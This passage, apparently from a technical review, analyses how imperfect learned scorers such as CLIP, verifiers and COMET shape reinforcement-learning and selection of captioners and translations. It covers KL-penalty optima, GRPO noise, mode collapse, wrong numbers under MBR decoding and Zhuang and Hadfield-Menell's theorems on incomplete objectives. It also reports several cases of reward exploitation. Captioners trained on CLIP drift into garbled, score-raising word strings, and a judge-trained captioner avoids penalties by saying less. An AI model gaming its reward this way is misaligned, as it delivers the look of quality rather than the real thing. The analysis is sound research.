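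An output that scores slightly higher than another can still be less common after optimization if it was much rarer under the reference policy. If the swapped caption is nine times as common as the right one under the reference policy, the right one becomes more common at the optimum only if its score is higher by more than β log 9, or about 2.2β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this relation in a simulation with two good answers, the better of which was rarer. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the optimized policy switched from the more common answer to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

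A learned scorer's accidental preferences can raise the overall error rate even when they cancel out on average. The scorer usually gives the same photograph and caption the same score every time, so training can exploit an accidental gap as readily as a meaningful one. Suppose the gap is 0.1 in favour of the right caption for half the photographs and 0.1 in favour of the swapped one for the other half, with β = 0.05 and an initial error share of 30% for every photograph. The error share falls to 5.5% in the first half and rises to 76% in the second, so the average rises from 30% to about 41%.

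With a very weak penalty, the optimal captioner almost always produces the higher-scoring caption of each pair, so its error share approaches the scorer's error rate. The CLIP model that scored 62% on SugarCrepe's swaps would push a captioner towards an error share of 38% if those pairs were typical. This would reduce errors in a captioner that swaps roles half the time, but increase them in one that swaps roles 10% of the time.

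This calculation assumes that the captioner can learn the scorer's preference for each photograph separately. A real captioner uses the same parameters for all photographs, so some accidental gaps will push those parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel. A preference for familiar wording would remain, because it pushes them in the same direction whenever the same words come up.

### Verifiers that err at random

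Other scorers are noisy in a different sense. They may accept an answer on one occasion and reject an equally good one on another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses this noise in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

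In their model, a verifier accepts correct answers at the true positive rate and incorrect ones at the false positive rate. J, known as Youden's index, is the first rate minus the second. If p is the probability of an incorrect answer, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J settles the outcome. If it is positive, incorrect answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if the two rates are equal, p does not move at all. Noise on the right side of this threshold only slows learning down. With a perfect verifier, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and with one that sometimes rejects correct answers, in proportion to 1/t.

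Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python programming tasks with artificial noise added to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

A verifier that cannot distinguish who is chasing whom accepts right and swapped captions at the same rate, so its J for that error is zero, exactly at the threshold. Its overall J can still be well above zero. In the example with three captions, the verifier accepts every right caption, every swapped one and none about a sleeping dog. Half of the wrong captions are initially swapped, so the false positive rate is 50% and J is 0.5. If J stayed at 0.5, training would eliminate all errors. But as the sleeping-dog captions disappear, the swapped ones become a larger share of the wrong captions, the false positive rate approaches 100%, and J falls to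 zero. Rad and colleagues do allow the two rates to change during training. A positive J measured at the start therefore does not guarantee that training will reduce an error the verifier cannot detect.

### Training favours the commoner form

So far, equal scores have meant unchanged odds. That is true of the optimum under a KL penalty, but the path of training can look quite different. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training without a penalty. Their policy has one adjustable number z_i, called a logit, for each outcome, and gives that outcome the probability p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k), a formula known as softmax. Gradient ascent on the average score changes each logit at the rate

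dz_i/dt = p_i a_i,

where the advantage a_i is the outcome's score minus the policy's current average. The factor p_i appears because the policy learns from an outcome only when it samples it. Subtracting one logit's rate from another's gives their theorem:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Suppose three captions have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and scores of 1, 1 and 0. The average score is 0.4, so the advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4. The log-odds of the first caption against the second grow at the rate 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the caption that was already more probable becomes even more probable relative to the other, although their scores are equal.

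The same equations determine how far it gets. The sum of the three logits stays constant during training, and so does the difference 1/exp(z₁) − 1/exp(z₂), since both of its terms fall at the same rate. Together, these two constraints determine the whole path, and the table below shows three points on it. The last two columns give the error share among the two high-scoring captions, with one column for each caption that could be the wrong one.

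| Commoner high-scoring caption | Rarer high-scoring caption | Low-scoring caption | Error share if the rarer is wrong | Error share if the commoner is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4% | 96% |

Training a captioner on a score that ignores roles can therefore appear to teach it structure. A captioner that already gets the roles right three times out of four gets better at them, while one that gets them wrong three times out of four ends up making the mistake almost every time. The average score rises identically in both cases.

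The effect needs a third, lower-scoring outcome, since two tied captions alone give no training signal. In this example, the odds eventually grow only about as fast as the square root of training time, because the advantages of both tied captions shrink as the low-scoring caption disappears. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the odds grow exponentially. Among tied outcomes with below-average scores, the effect reverses, and the more common one loses probability faster.

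Sinha and colleagues also trained a policy to move through a grid with two destinations of equal reward, one reachable by thirty-five paths and the other by seven. Early in GRPO training, the policy reached both, but by the end nearly every run went to the one with more paths, despite a bonus for random behaviour. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the correct answer that was most probable at the start likewise eventually displaces the other correct ones.

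These derivations give each outcome its own logit. In a language model, captions share parameters, so making one more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The common form could therefore gain more or less than the equations predict.

### What a KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But a KL penalty changes the objective, so this condition excludes KL regularization, and their proof has no penalty term. Elsewhere in the paper, they make a weaker claim that the mathematics does support, which is that a penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning.

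With the penalty included, each logit changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i × {a_i − β [log(p_i / π_ref(i)) − KL]},

where KL is the policy's current divergence from the reference. In effect, the penalty deducts points from any caption that has become more common than it used to be. When training starts from the reference policy, there is nothing to deduct yet, and the log-odds in the example begin to grow at 0.12 exactly as before. As the commoner caption gains more than the rarer one, it also loses more points. Exact gradient ascent eventually brings the odds back to three to one, as the formula for π* requires.

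The return can be very slow. Once the policy has almost stopped producing the low-scoring caption, the log-odds fall back at a rate of 2βp₁p₂ times their distance from the reference value. If the odds have reached eight to one and β is 0.001, that is about 0.0002 per unit of time, compared with the initial rise of 0.12. A developer who stops training when the score levels off would stop before the log-odds return.

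GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had preferred before training. GX-Chen and colleagues do not report how strong that preference was, and if it was extreme, the optimal policy would also answer 1 almost every time. But the optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Those more likely resulted from chance in the early samples followed by the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

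The trained policy may also depart from π* because it cannot represent that distribution. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. The policy chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it chooses the third without access to the first. Nine sequences pass, and the filtered model would spread its probability over all of them. With β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous digit. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Tied outputs did not keep their odds because this policy could pass reliably only by producing less varied sequences. A captioner that handles one sentence pattern more reliably than others might narrow its output in the same way, and the effect on structure would depend on the pattern.

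The penalty in the software may also differ from the one in the formula. Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient is wrong. If one common estimator is added directly to the training loss, its gradient averages zero, so it doesn't systematically pull the policy towards the reference policy. GRPO's KL penalty also has a biased gradient. When the policy makes a single choice between outcomes, this is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which measures the distance in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. The optimum then has a different formula, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that tied outputs still keep their reference odds.

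*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every output some probability if the reference policy does. The paper concludes that collapse to a few outputs is impossible, but a probability can be above zero and still so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that no sample will ever contain the output. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that under a fixed penalty, nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy once its lead over the second best is large enough relative to β. It also reports that models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty lost their variety of strategies, and then their accuracy, late in training. The theorem doesn't cover outputs with equal scores, which under the formula should still keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference policy.

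Two of these groups propose ways to keep tied outputs from displacing one another. GX-Chen and colleagues take the outputs above a quality threshold and raise the scores of the rare ones, so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues divide each score by the outcome's frequency, which makes probabilities proportional to scores. In a test that asked a model to find all the causal diagrams consistent with some data, their method raised the fraction found from 16% to 44%.

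Both methods rely on high-scoring outputs being worth keeping. If the scorer can't distinguish a correct caption from one with the roles swapped, they would make the two equally common. The error rate within the pair would then be 50%, which is an improvement for a captioner that started at 75% but a decline for one that started at 25%. The result is worse with more objects. Three colours can be assigned to three objects, one each, in six ways, and only one matches the picture, so a policy that produced all six equally often would be wrong 83% of the time.

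### Small gaps take long to learn

Even when the scorer gives the right caption a higher score, training may end before the policy learns to produce it. Razin and colleagues prove that nearly equal scores slow training down by at least a certain amount. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. For each prompt, the variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs of the policy, and the bound uses the average variance over the training prompts at the start of training. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the score.

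For two captions whose scores differ by δ, the variance is p₁p₂δ², so making the gap ten times smaller raises the bound by a factor of about 4.6. The actual slowdown is tenfold under Sinha and colleagues' equation, where the log-odds of the two captions change at the rate 2p₁p₂δ. Dividing all scores and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio δ/β, but the policy takes ten times as long to reach it.

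Overall variance can be high even when the reward barely separates a right caption from a wrong one. Suppose the right caption scores 1, the swapped one 0.99 and the one about the sleeping dog 0, with the original probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The variance is about 0.16, which is plenty for learning, but the difference between the right and the swapped caption contributes only about one ten-thousandth of it. The captioner quickly stops writing about sleeping dogs, and then almost no variance is left for learning who is chasing whom.

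GRPO standardizes rewards within each sampled group. If all the captions in a group score either 0.99 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap as large as a gap between 0 and 1 would have been. This could speed up the learning of structure, but it enlarges accidental gaps just as much. It does not seem to remove the slowdown entirely, since Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO.

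They also prove that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly. For any starting policy, in a setting where each output has its own logit, some perfectly accurate reward model improves true quality arbitrarily more slowly than another that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed by scoring one very good output well above all the others. By the same logic, a scorer that does better on near-miss pairs need not produce a captioner with fewer structural errors, because the outcome also depends on the size of the score differences and on how often the captioner produces both members of a pair.

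### When structure competes with what the scorer rewards

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a more pessimistic result. It describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value, and gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

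Their first theorem is that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is an exchange argument. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so optimization would not have converged.

That may not be a bad outcome overall, since the rewarded attributes have improved. The second theorem shows that it is bad if, roughly, no gain in some attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in another within the constraint. Then, if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes people's overall benefit below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition some incomplete objective is not guaranteed to cause such a loss.

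They illustrate the model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total falls to about 14.1.

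Whether structure suffers in this way depends on whether getting it right leaves less room for something the scorer rewards. This can happen in a caption with a word limit. If the scorer gives points for every object named, "dog, cat, sofa, lamp, rug" scores higher than "a dog chases a cat", where the verb takes up a word that could name another object. Something similar could happen to a model that works through a picture before answering, if its text is limited in length and checking who does what uses it up. Correct binding may also need network capacity that could otherwise be used to recognize more objects.

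The captions "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" have the same length and name the same things, so writing the wrong one frees no resources and the exchange argument doesn't apply. If getting the order right doesn't use resources indirectly either, the captions have equal scores, and the optimum under a KL penalty keeps their odds the same as in the reference policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also assume that the system optimizes its objective completely, whereas a KL penalty stops a policy well short of that.

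Competition for words may not show up in a count of structural errors. A bare list of objects describes no relations between them, so it contains no errors about relations. A captioner that drifts towards such lists would make fewer structural errors while its captions conveyed less about relations, such as who is chasing whom.

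## Image captions trained on CLIP similarity

Human captions in public datasets often mention only the most prominent objects, so a captioner trained to imitate them leaves out the details that distinguish one picture from another. To address this, *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP's similarity score as a reward for training a captioner. CLIP can score a caption without a human caption for comparison, so its reward might encourage those details.

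The captioner took image features from a version of CLIP and fed them to a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. It was trained to imitate the human captions in COCO for 15 passes through the data, then trained on a reward for another 25. The CLIP reward, called CLIP-S, is the cosine similarity between picture and caption multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero.

For each picture, the captioner wrote one caption by always taking the likeliest next word, known as greedy decoding. It wrote another by beam search, which keeps several promising partial captions at each step. Training then moved the captioner's parameters in the direction

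[R(beam) − R(greedy)] × ∇ log P(beam),

where R is the reward and P the captioner's probability. The beam-search caption becomes more likely if it outscores the greedy one and less likely if it scores lower. If the two captions differ only in who is chasing whom and CLIP scores them equally, the bracket is zero. The objective has no KL penalty.

### Better retrieval, worse sentences

Cho and colleagues compared five training settings. One used imitation alone, and the other four added a reward, which was CLIP-S, CIDEr, a mixture of the two, or CLIP-S with a reward for grammar. CIDEr measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same picture, giving more weight to rarer sequences. The table shows results on COCO's test pictures, except in the last column, which uses a separate set annotated for relations.

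| Reward | CIDEr | Right picture found first (%) | Relation words found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 27.5 |

In the retrieval test, a CLIP model ranked the pictures by similarity to each generated caption. Training on CLIP-S nearly doubled the share of captions for which the correct picture ranked first, raising it above the 29.5% for human captions. But both the reward and the test used CLIP, so the improvement partly shows that the captioner had learned to write captions that CLIP scores highly.

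The captions became ungrammatical. One for a picture of parked aeroplanes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Another began "black black dog with macaroni and macaroni plate". Some of the fall in CIDEr reflects correct details that no human caption mentions, such as a blue sign in a street scene, but a fall from 110.3 to 11.2 is far too large for these details to be the main reason.

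Words like "motion", "stance" and "area" turn up at the end of captions for aeroplanes, zebras, elephants and cyclists alike. This suggests something more systematic than grammar drifting because CLIP-S barely rewards it. These words probably raised the score slightly for many pictures, so training reinforced them.

### What the grammar reward repaired

To fix the sentences, Cho and colleagues made ungrammatical captions by damaging human ones. They applied one of five operations at random: repeating a phrase, removing a phrase, inserting random words, "swapping" words or shuffling the whole caption. In their published code, the swap replaces words with random ones from the vocabulary rather than exchanging two words in the caption. Only shuffling is designed to test word order alone.

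They added a small network, the grammar head, that takes the text encoder's vector for a caption and estimates the probability that the caption is grammatical. They trained the head and the text encoder together on intact and damaged captions, while continuing CLIP's usual training on matching pairs and leaving the image encoder unchanged. The new reward was twice CLIP-S plus the head's probability, which gives grammar considerable weight. Raising CLIP-S from 0.76 to 0.86, roughly the difference between the imitation-only captioner and the one trained on CLIP-S, adds only 0.2 to the reward, while changing a caption from clearly grammatical to clearly ungrammatical subtracts almost 1.

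CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the repeated words and meaningless endings mostly disappeared. The retrained text vector must therefore carry enough information to tell ordinary captions from badly broken ones. This does not establish that the encoder can represent word order, because repeated, inserted and replaced words all change the word counts, so even a bag of words could detect many of them. Cho and colleagues do not report how well the head recognized shuffled captions. Because they retrained the encoder, even success at recognizing shuffled captions would not show that the original vectors contained word order.

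Detecting a shuffle is also easier than detecting exchanged roles. The words of "a dog chases a cat" have 60 possible orders. Only one of the other 59 is "a cat chases a dog", and most of the rest are nonsense. The head also never receives the image, and both chasing captions are grammatical, so it cannot determine which is correct and at best would give them the same probability. Retraining might have made the similarity part of the reward more sensitive to roles as a side effect, but Cho and colleagues did not test this on swapped captions.

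### Whether the captions describe relations correctly

Cho and colleagues tried to measure how well captions describe relations. They collected 1,000 pictures and asked five people to describe each, marking the phrases for background, objects and relations. The relation score is the average share of words from the relation phrases that occur in the generated caption. The captioner with the grammar reward scored highest, at 27.5%.

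This score cannot detect role errors. If the human phrase is "chasing", a caption gets full credit for containing that word, regardless of which animal it says is chasing the other. The score also doesn't penalize wrong statements, so a captioner can raise its score by mentioning more things. The code counts a word as found even when its letters occur inside another word, so any caption with "painting" also contains "in". The captions trained on the CLIP-S reward were garbled but scored 24.9%, higher than those from both imitation and CIDEr training, which shows that the score depends little on coherence.

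Human judgements are more informative. For each of five criteria, ten people compared captions for 50 pictures and chose the better one or marked a tie. The comparison included the captioner trained with the grammar reward but not the one trained on CLIP-S alone.

| Criterion | Against imitation: wins / losses (%) | Against CIDEr training: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 / 41.8 | 51.0 / 30.8 |
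| Background | 52.8 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 25.4 |
| Objects | 52.0 / 36.6 | 55.2 / 32.8 |
| Attributes | 57.2 / 36.8 | 55.8 / 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 / 44.2 | 49.2 / 39.6 |

On relations, people were almost evenly split between Cho and colleagues' captions and those from the imitation-trained model, at 223 to 221 of 500 judgements (44.6% to 44.2%), although the paper says people strongly preferred its captions on all criteria. The reward improved the attributes people saw in captions but left relations about the same, as one would expect from a scorer that is sensitive to "red" but hardly to who is chasing whom.

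The lead over the CIDEr-trained captioner is larger, about 246 judgements to 198. If all judgements were independent, a gap that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the same ten people judged all 50 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than that. The CLIP-trained captioner may also have won on relations because CIDEr training had made its opponent's captions vague, not because of anything CLIP contributed. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) found in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* that training on CIDEr narrows a captioner's vocabulary. One of their models used 577 different words across the test captions, compared with 878 for the same model trained only by imitation. They attribute this to CIDEr training favouring words the policy already samples often. Another of their captioners gave four different pictures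 the same caption and never used the words "tied" and "docked", which two of the pictures needed.

None of these results measure how often any captioner swapped roles. A person may prefer the relations in one caption because they are correct, or just because the verb is more specific. Attributes raise the same problem, since a caption can name more colours and still attach some to the wrong objects.

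Ordinary photographs may also offer few chances to make the error. Cho and colleagues print captions for seven pictures in their appendix. The captioner trained on CLIP-S alone used "near" in five of them, and the CIDEr-trained one used "next to" in four. Swapping the objects around "near" does not change the meaning. Other captions describe people riding bicycles, where a captioner can get the roles right from knowledge of the language alone. A useful test would need pictures in which both arrangements are plausible, so that the captioner must rely on the image to choose between them.

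### Changing the scorer or the training method

Two papers from 2024 reproduced the collapse and fixed it in different ways. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) trained captioners on CLIP-S with three types of image features. Their CIDEr scores were 110 to 127 after imitation but only 1.1 to 3.1 after training on CLIP-S, and each caption contained about 9 to 12 repeated words instead of about 1.5. Training on PAC-S, a related score from a CLIP model tuned on cleaner captions, lowered CIDEr less, to between 32 and 51.

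For their repair, Self-Cap, they took broken captions from captioners trained with the two scores and added them as wrong answers when retraining CLIP. The retrained model then served as the reward for a new captioner, whose CIDEr reached 72 to 83. This retraining changes the similarity score itself because the broken captions are compared with the picture, whereas Cho and colleagues' grammar head scores the caption alone.

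Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues also tried wrong captions made by hand, including some with two words exchanged, which come closest to a role swap. Using only the handmade captions gave a CIDEr of 41.2, using only the captioners' own broken output gave 81.4, and using both gave 60.4. The captioners' own failures probably worked better because they are the failures that training produces. But unless the broken captioners often wrote fluent sentences with the roles exchanged, the retrained scorer could recognize most of the wrong captions by their repetition, without learning much about roles.

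The other repair leaves CLIP's score unchanged. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, have the captioner write five captions, use CLIP-S to pick the best, and raise its probability relative to the other four. The loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty and measures these changes against the reference policy. With the same score as reward, CIDEr stayed between 79 and 83. For one type of image features, CLIP-S reached 0.825, close to the 0.851 from self-critical training, which had a CIDEr of 1.1.

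CLIP's weak sensitivity to grammar is therefore not enough to ruin a captioner. The damage also depends on how strongly the score is optimized and by what method. The new method differs from self-critical training in more than the penalty, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty. If the method works as the formula for the optimal policy suggests, captions with exchanged roles would stay about as common, relative to the correct versions, as they were after imitation. Both 2024 papers measure fluency, similarity and retrieval, none of which would show whether that happened.

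### Larger captioners and a test of relations

More recent captioners are large vision-language models that can write a detailed paragraph about a picture. *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a better test for them. For each picture, a language model wrote five questions about relations and positions, people checked the questions, and another language model answers them using only the caption. The test also scores attributes, and an attribute counts only when the caption gives it to the right object or a similar one. Calling the dog orange earns no credit for an orange cat, so the attribute score at least partly tests binding.

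Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Re³Cap* to evaluate five captioners, each trained with GRPO, a small KL penalty and one of several rewards. One reward was CLIP's similarity score. Another, from the same group's earlier paper *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026), uses the caption to find similar captions in a large collection and checks whether their pictures resemble one another and the original. The results below are for 500 COCO photographs, mostly of people. The attribute score combines accuracy and coverage, and the relation score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues supply the starting figures for LLaVA.

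| Captioner | Attributes before | Attributes, CLIP reward | Relations before | Relations, CLIP reward | Relations, search reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.3 | 53.2 | 14.4 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.7 | 53.4 | 20.5 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.3 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 44.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.7 | 54.8 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.7 | 54.7 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 39.5 |

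Training on CLIP did not lower any captioner's relation score here. On a second set of 500 pictures, it raised the score of four captioners and slightly lowered that of the strongest, from 40.7 to 39.8. The search reward usually helped more. Training on CLIP raised Qwen2.5-VL's attribute score by almost eight points but did not improve its relation score. Jia and colleagues argue that CLIP-based rewards are prone to exploitation because such models reason poorly about composition. Their results show smaller gains from CLIP, which is consistent with a blind spot for composition, but they do not show captioners getting relations wrong more often.

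They do not show the opposite either, because the test treats a missing relation like a wrong one, so a captioner that writes more will answer more of the questions. The search reward raised the share of objects that Qwen2-VL mentioned from 62% to 72%, while the share of its mentioned objects that were correct stayed at 81%. Much of the gain in relations probably also came from saying more. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests this. When they rewarded a captioner for objects only, its relation score rose from 27.9 to 29.4. When they rewarded relations only, it rose to 28.9. The difference is about 14 questions out of 2,500, so rewarding relations directly had no visible advantage.

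The language model can answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", so its answers could separate captions that omit a relation, which should get "n/a", from captions that reverse it, which should get a wrong "yes" or "no". The published tables combine these two kinds of failure. *CCCaption* (2026) similarly distinguishes completeness, how many of the picture's facts a caption covers, from correctness, how many of the caption's facts the picture supports. If the picture shows a dog chasing a cat, leaving out who is chasing whom lowers only completeness, while writing "a cat chases a dog" lowers correctness too.

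CLIP also misses the later part of long captions because it reads at most 77 tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 pairs of original and altered captions that averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the altered detail came after CLIP's limit and the score did not change. A captioner trained on that score would get no direct signal about relations described after the limit, even if CLIP represented relations perfectly.

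A stronger scorer does not necessarily solve the problem. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged captions from a 32-billion-parameter captioner. When the judge gave each caption a single mark out of ten, training lowered the captioner's score on spatial relations from 57.9 to 55.6, or to 57.2 if the judge also had a reference caption. The captions became shorter and contained fewer false statements but left out more facts. The spatial score again combines accuracy with coverage, so the fall to 55.6 could come entirely from relations that the captioner stopped mentioning. When the same judge instead listed the differences between the caption and a reference, checked each against the picture and counted the errors on both sides, the spatial score rose to 64.2. The judge could evidently recognize many spatial errors, but the single mark also let the captioner avoid them by saying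 less.

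## Translations chosen and trained with learned metrics

The captioning experiments included no count of a specific error separate from the reward. Such a count is easier in translation. If a German sentence contains the year 1970, the English version should too, and a short program can check most such cases. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked numbers and names in this way to study what happens when a system uses a learned metric to choose which translation to return.

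The metric was COMET, which predicts how a human judge would score a translation, given the source sentence and a reference translation. Like CLIP, it first condenses each sentence separately into a single vector. A small network then computes the score from the three vectors.

### Choosing the most typical sample

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, picks the translation with the lowest expected loss when the true translation is unknown. The system uses its own samples as stand-ins for the truth. In Amrhein and Sennrich's version, the translation model draws 100 samples, the metric compares each one with all the others, and the system returns the one with the highest average score. For a source sentence x and a set of samples S, it returns the h in S that maximizes

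(1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, h′),

where the sum runs over all h′ in S, and u is the metric with h′ in place of the reference. As in best-of-n sampling, all the optimization is selection, but here each candidate's score depends on the other samples, which makes the procedure a kind of vote.

Suppose 70 of the 100 samples give the correct year, 1970, the other 30 give 1980, and they are otherwise equally good. If the metric deducts δ whenever two sentences give different years, a candidate with 1970 loses 0.3δ on average and one with 1980 loses 0.7δ, so candidates with the correct year score 0.4δ higher. If δ is zero, all candidates tie, and a random tie-break returns the wrong year 30% of the time, the same as picking a sample at random. If δ is small, other differences between the candidates can easily outweigh 0.4δ.

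The vote can also favor the wrong year. If 70 of the samples contain 1980, that year wins by 0.4δ, and a more sensitive metric makes the error more likely. COMET also receives the source sentence, which could in principle correct this, but only if the score depends enough on the source's numbers. Swapped roles and lost negations are especially prone to this problem because there is usually only one way to make each error, so the wrong samples support one another, whereas wrong years can differ and split the vote.

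### More wrong numbers with COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich trained one model to translate German to English and another to translate English to German, each on about 5.6 million sentence pairs, and tested them on about 1,000 sentences in each direction. Their program compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. The first two columns of results give the F1 score, which combines the share of the source's numbers that appear in the translation with the share of the translation's numbers that appear in the source.

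| Translation chosen by | Numbers matched, German–English (%) | Numbers matched, English–German (%) | Genuine number errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 model | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 model | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6 |

chrF++ resembles BLEU but mainly compares sequences of characters, and neither metric has learned parameters. The program raises some false alarms, for example when a translator turns "3 pm" into "15:00", and even human translations match only about 93% of the time. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers in the MBR outputs by hand. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers with each type of metric, so the differences in the last column come from real mistakes, such as a translation that says the musician left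 the band in 1980.

A wrong year is an error of content, since the translation contains something the source does not. It is still relevant to structural errors because the mechanism is the same, in that the difference barely affects the score. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed some translations with reversed polarity, where a statement became its denial or vice versa, but they call this evidence anecdotal and give no count.

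The table does not show that selection made wrong numbers more common than they were among the samples, because neither the paper nor its appendices give an error count for randomly drawn samples. If 20% of the numbers in the samples were wrong, both the 2020 and 2021 COMET models reduced the error rate. If 10% were wrong, the 2020 model reduced it and the 2021 model raised it. In the cases Amrhein and Sennrich first noticed, most samples had the right number and COMET selected one that did not, so a random draw would usually have done better. But they found these cases by looking for odd choices, and cases where selection removed an error would not have stood out.

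Because the metrics chose among samples from the same translation models, comparing them shows that COMET left in or selected errors that BLEU and chrF++ avoided. A developer who replaced beam search with COMET-based MBR would get more wrong numbers, but part of that increase comes from sampling, since random samples are often worse than beam search output.

In an experiment reported in an appendix, the system chose the sample closest to two human translations instead of the one closest to the other samples. With the 2021 COMET model, number matching rose from 82.4% to 91.4% for German–English, slightly above BLEU's 90.8% in the same test, and from 77.1% to 86.0% for English–German. Much of that model's 16.6% error rate therefore seems to come from using flawed samples as references, which it was not trained to do. Number matching hardly changed with the 2020 model, so that model's weakness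 is not specific to MBR.

### What a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly with a sensitivity analysis, in which they changed one thing in a human translation and recorded how far its average score against the same 100 samples fell. With the 2020 model, the score fell by an average of 0.037 for an altered number, 0.068 for an altered name and 0.232 for an altered ordinary noun. Replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one lowered it by more than 1.2.

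Some of these changes are not quite comparable, because adding a letter to a noun usually produces a misspelling, while adding a digit to a number produces another valid number. Replacing the entire word is a fairer comparison. A different number lowered the score by 0.064 for German–English and 0.040 for English–German, while a different noun lowered it by 0.320 and 0.347, still at least five times as much.

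The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence had an average absolute difference of 0.111. A wrong number lowers the score by about a third of that, so an ordinary difference in wording can outweigh it. The effect of a score gap depends on its size relative to β in training with a KL penalty, and relative to the other score differences among the candidates in selection.

This also explains why COMET had done well on an earlier test. In a 2021 evaluation of metrics, it usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with a swapped number. The two translations differed only in that number, so even a tiny penalty for the error was enough to pass. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and the other differences can outweigh the penalty. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for translation metrics, therefore includes harder items in which the wrong translation resembles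 the reference more closely than the right one does.

The metric was more sensitive when Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations as references and altered the beam-search output. It was still least sensitive to changes in numbers and most sensitive to changes in nouns. Its score dropped by 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns.

### Retraining COMET on planted errors
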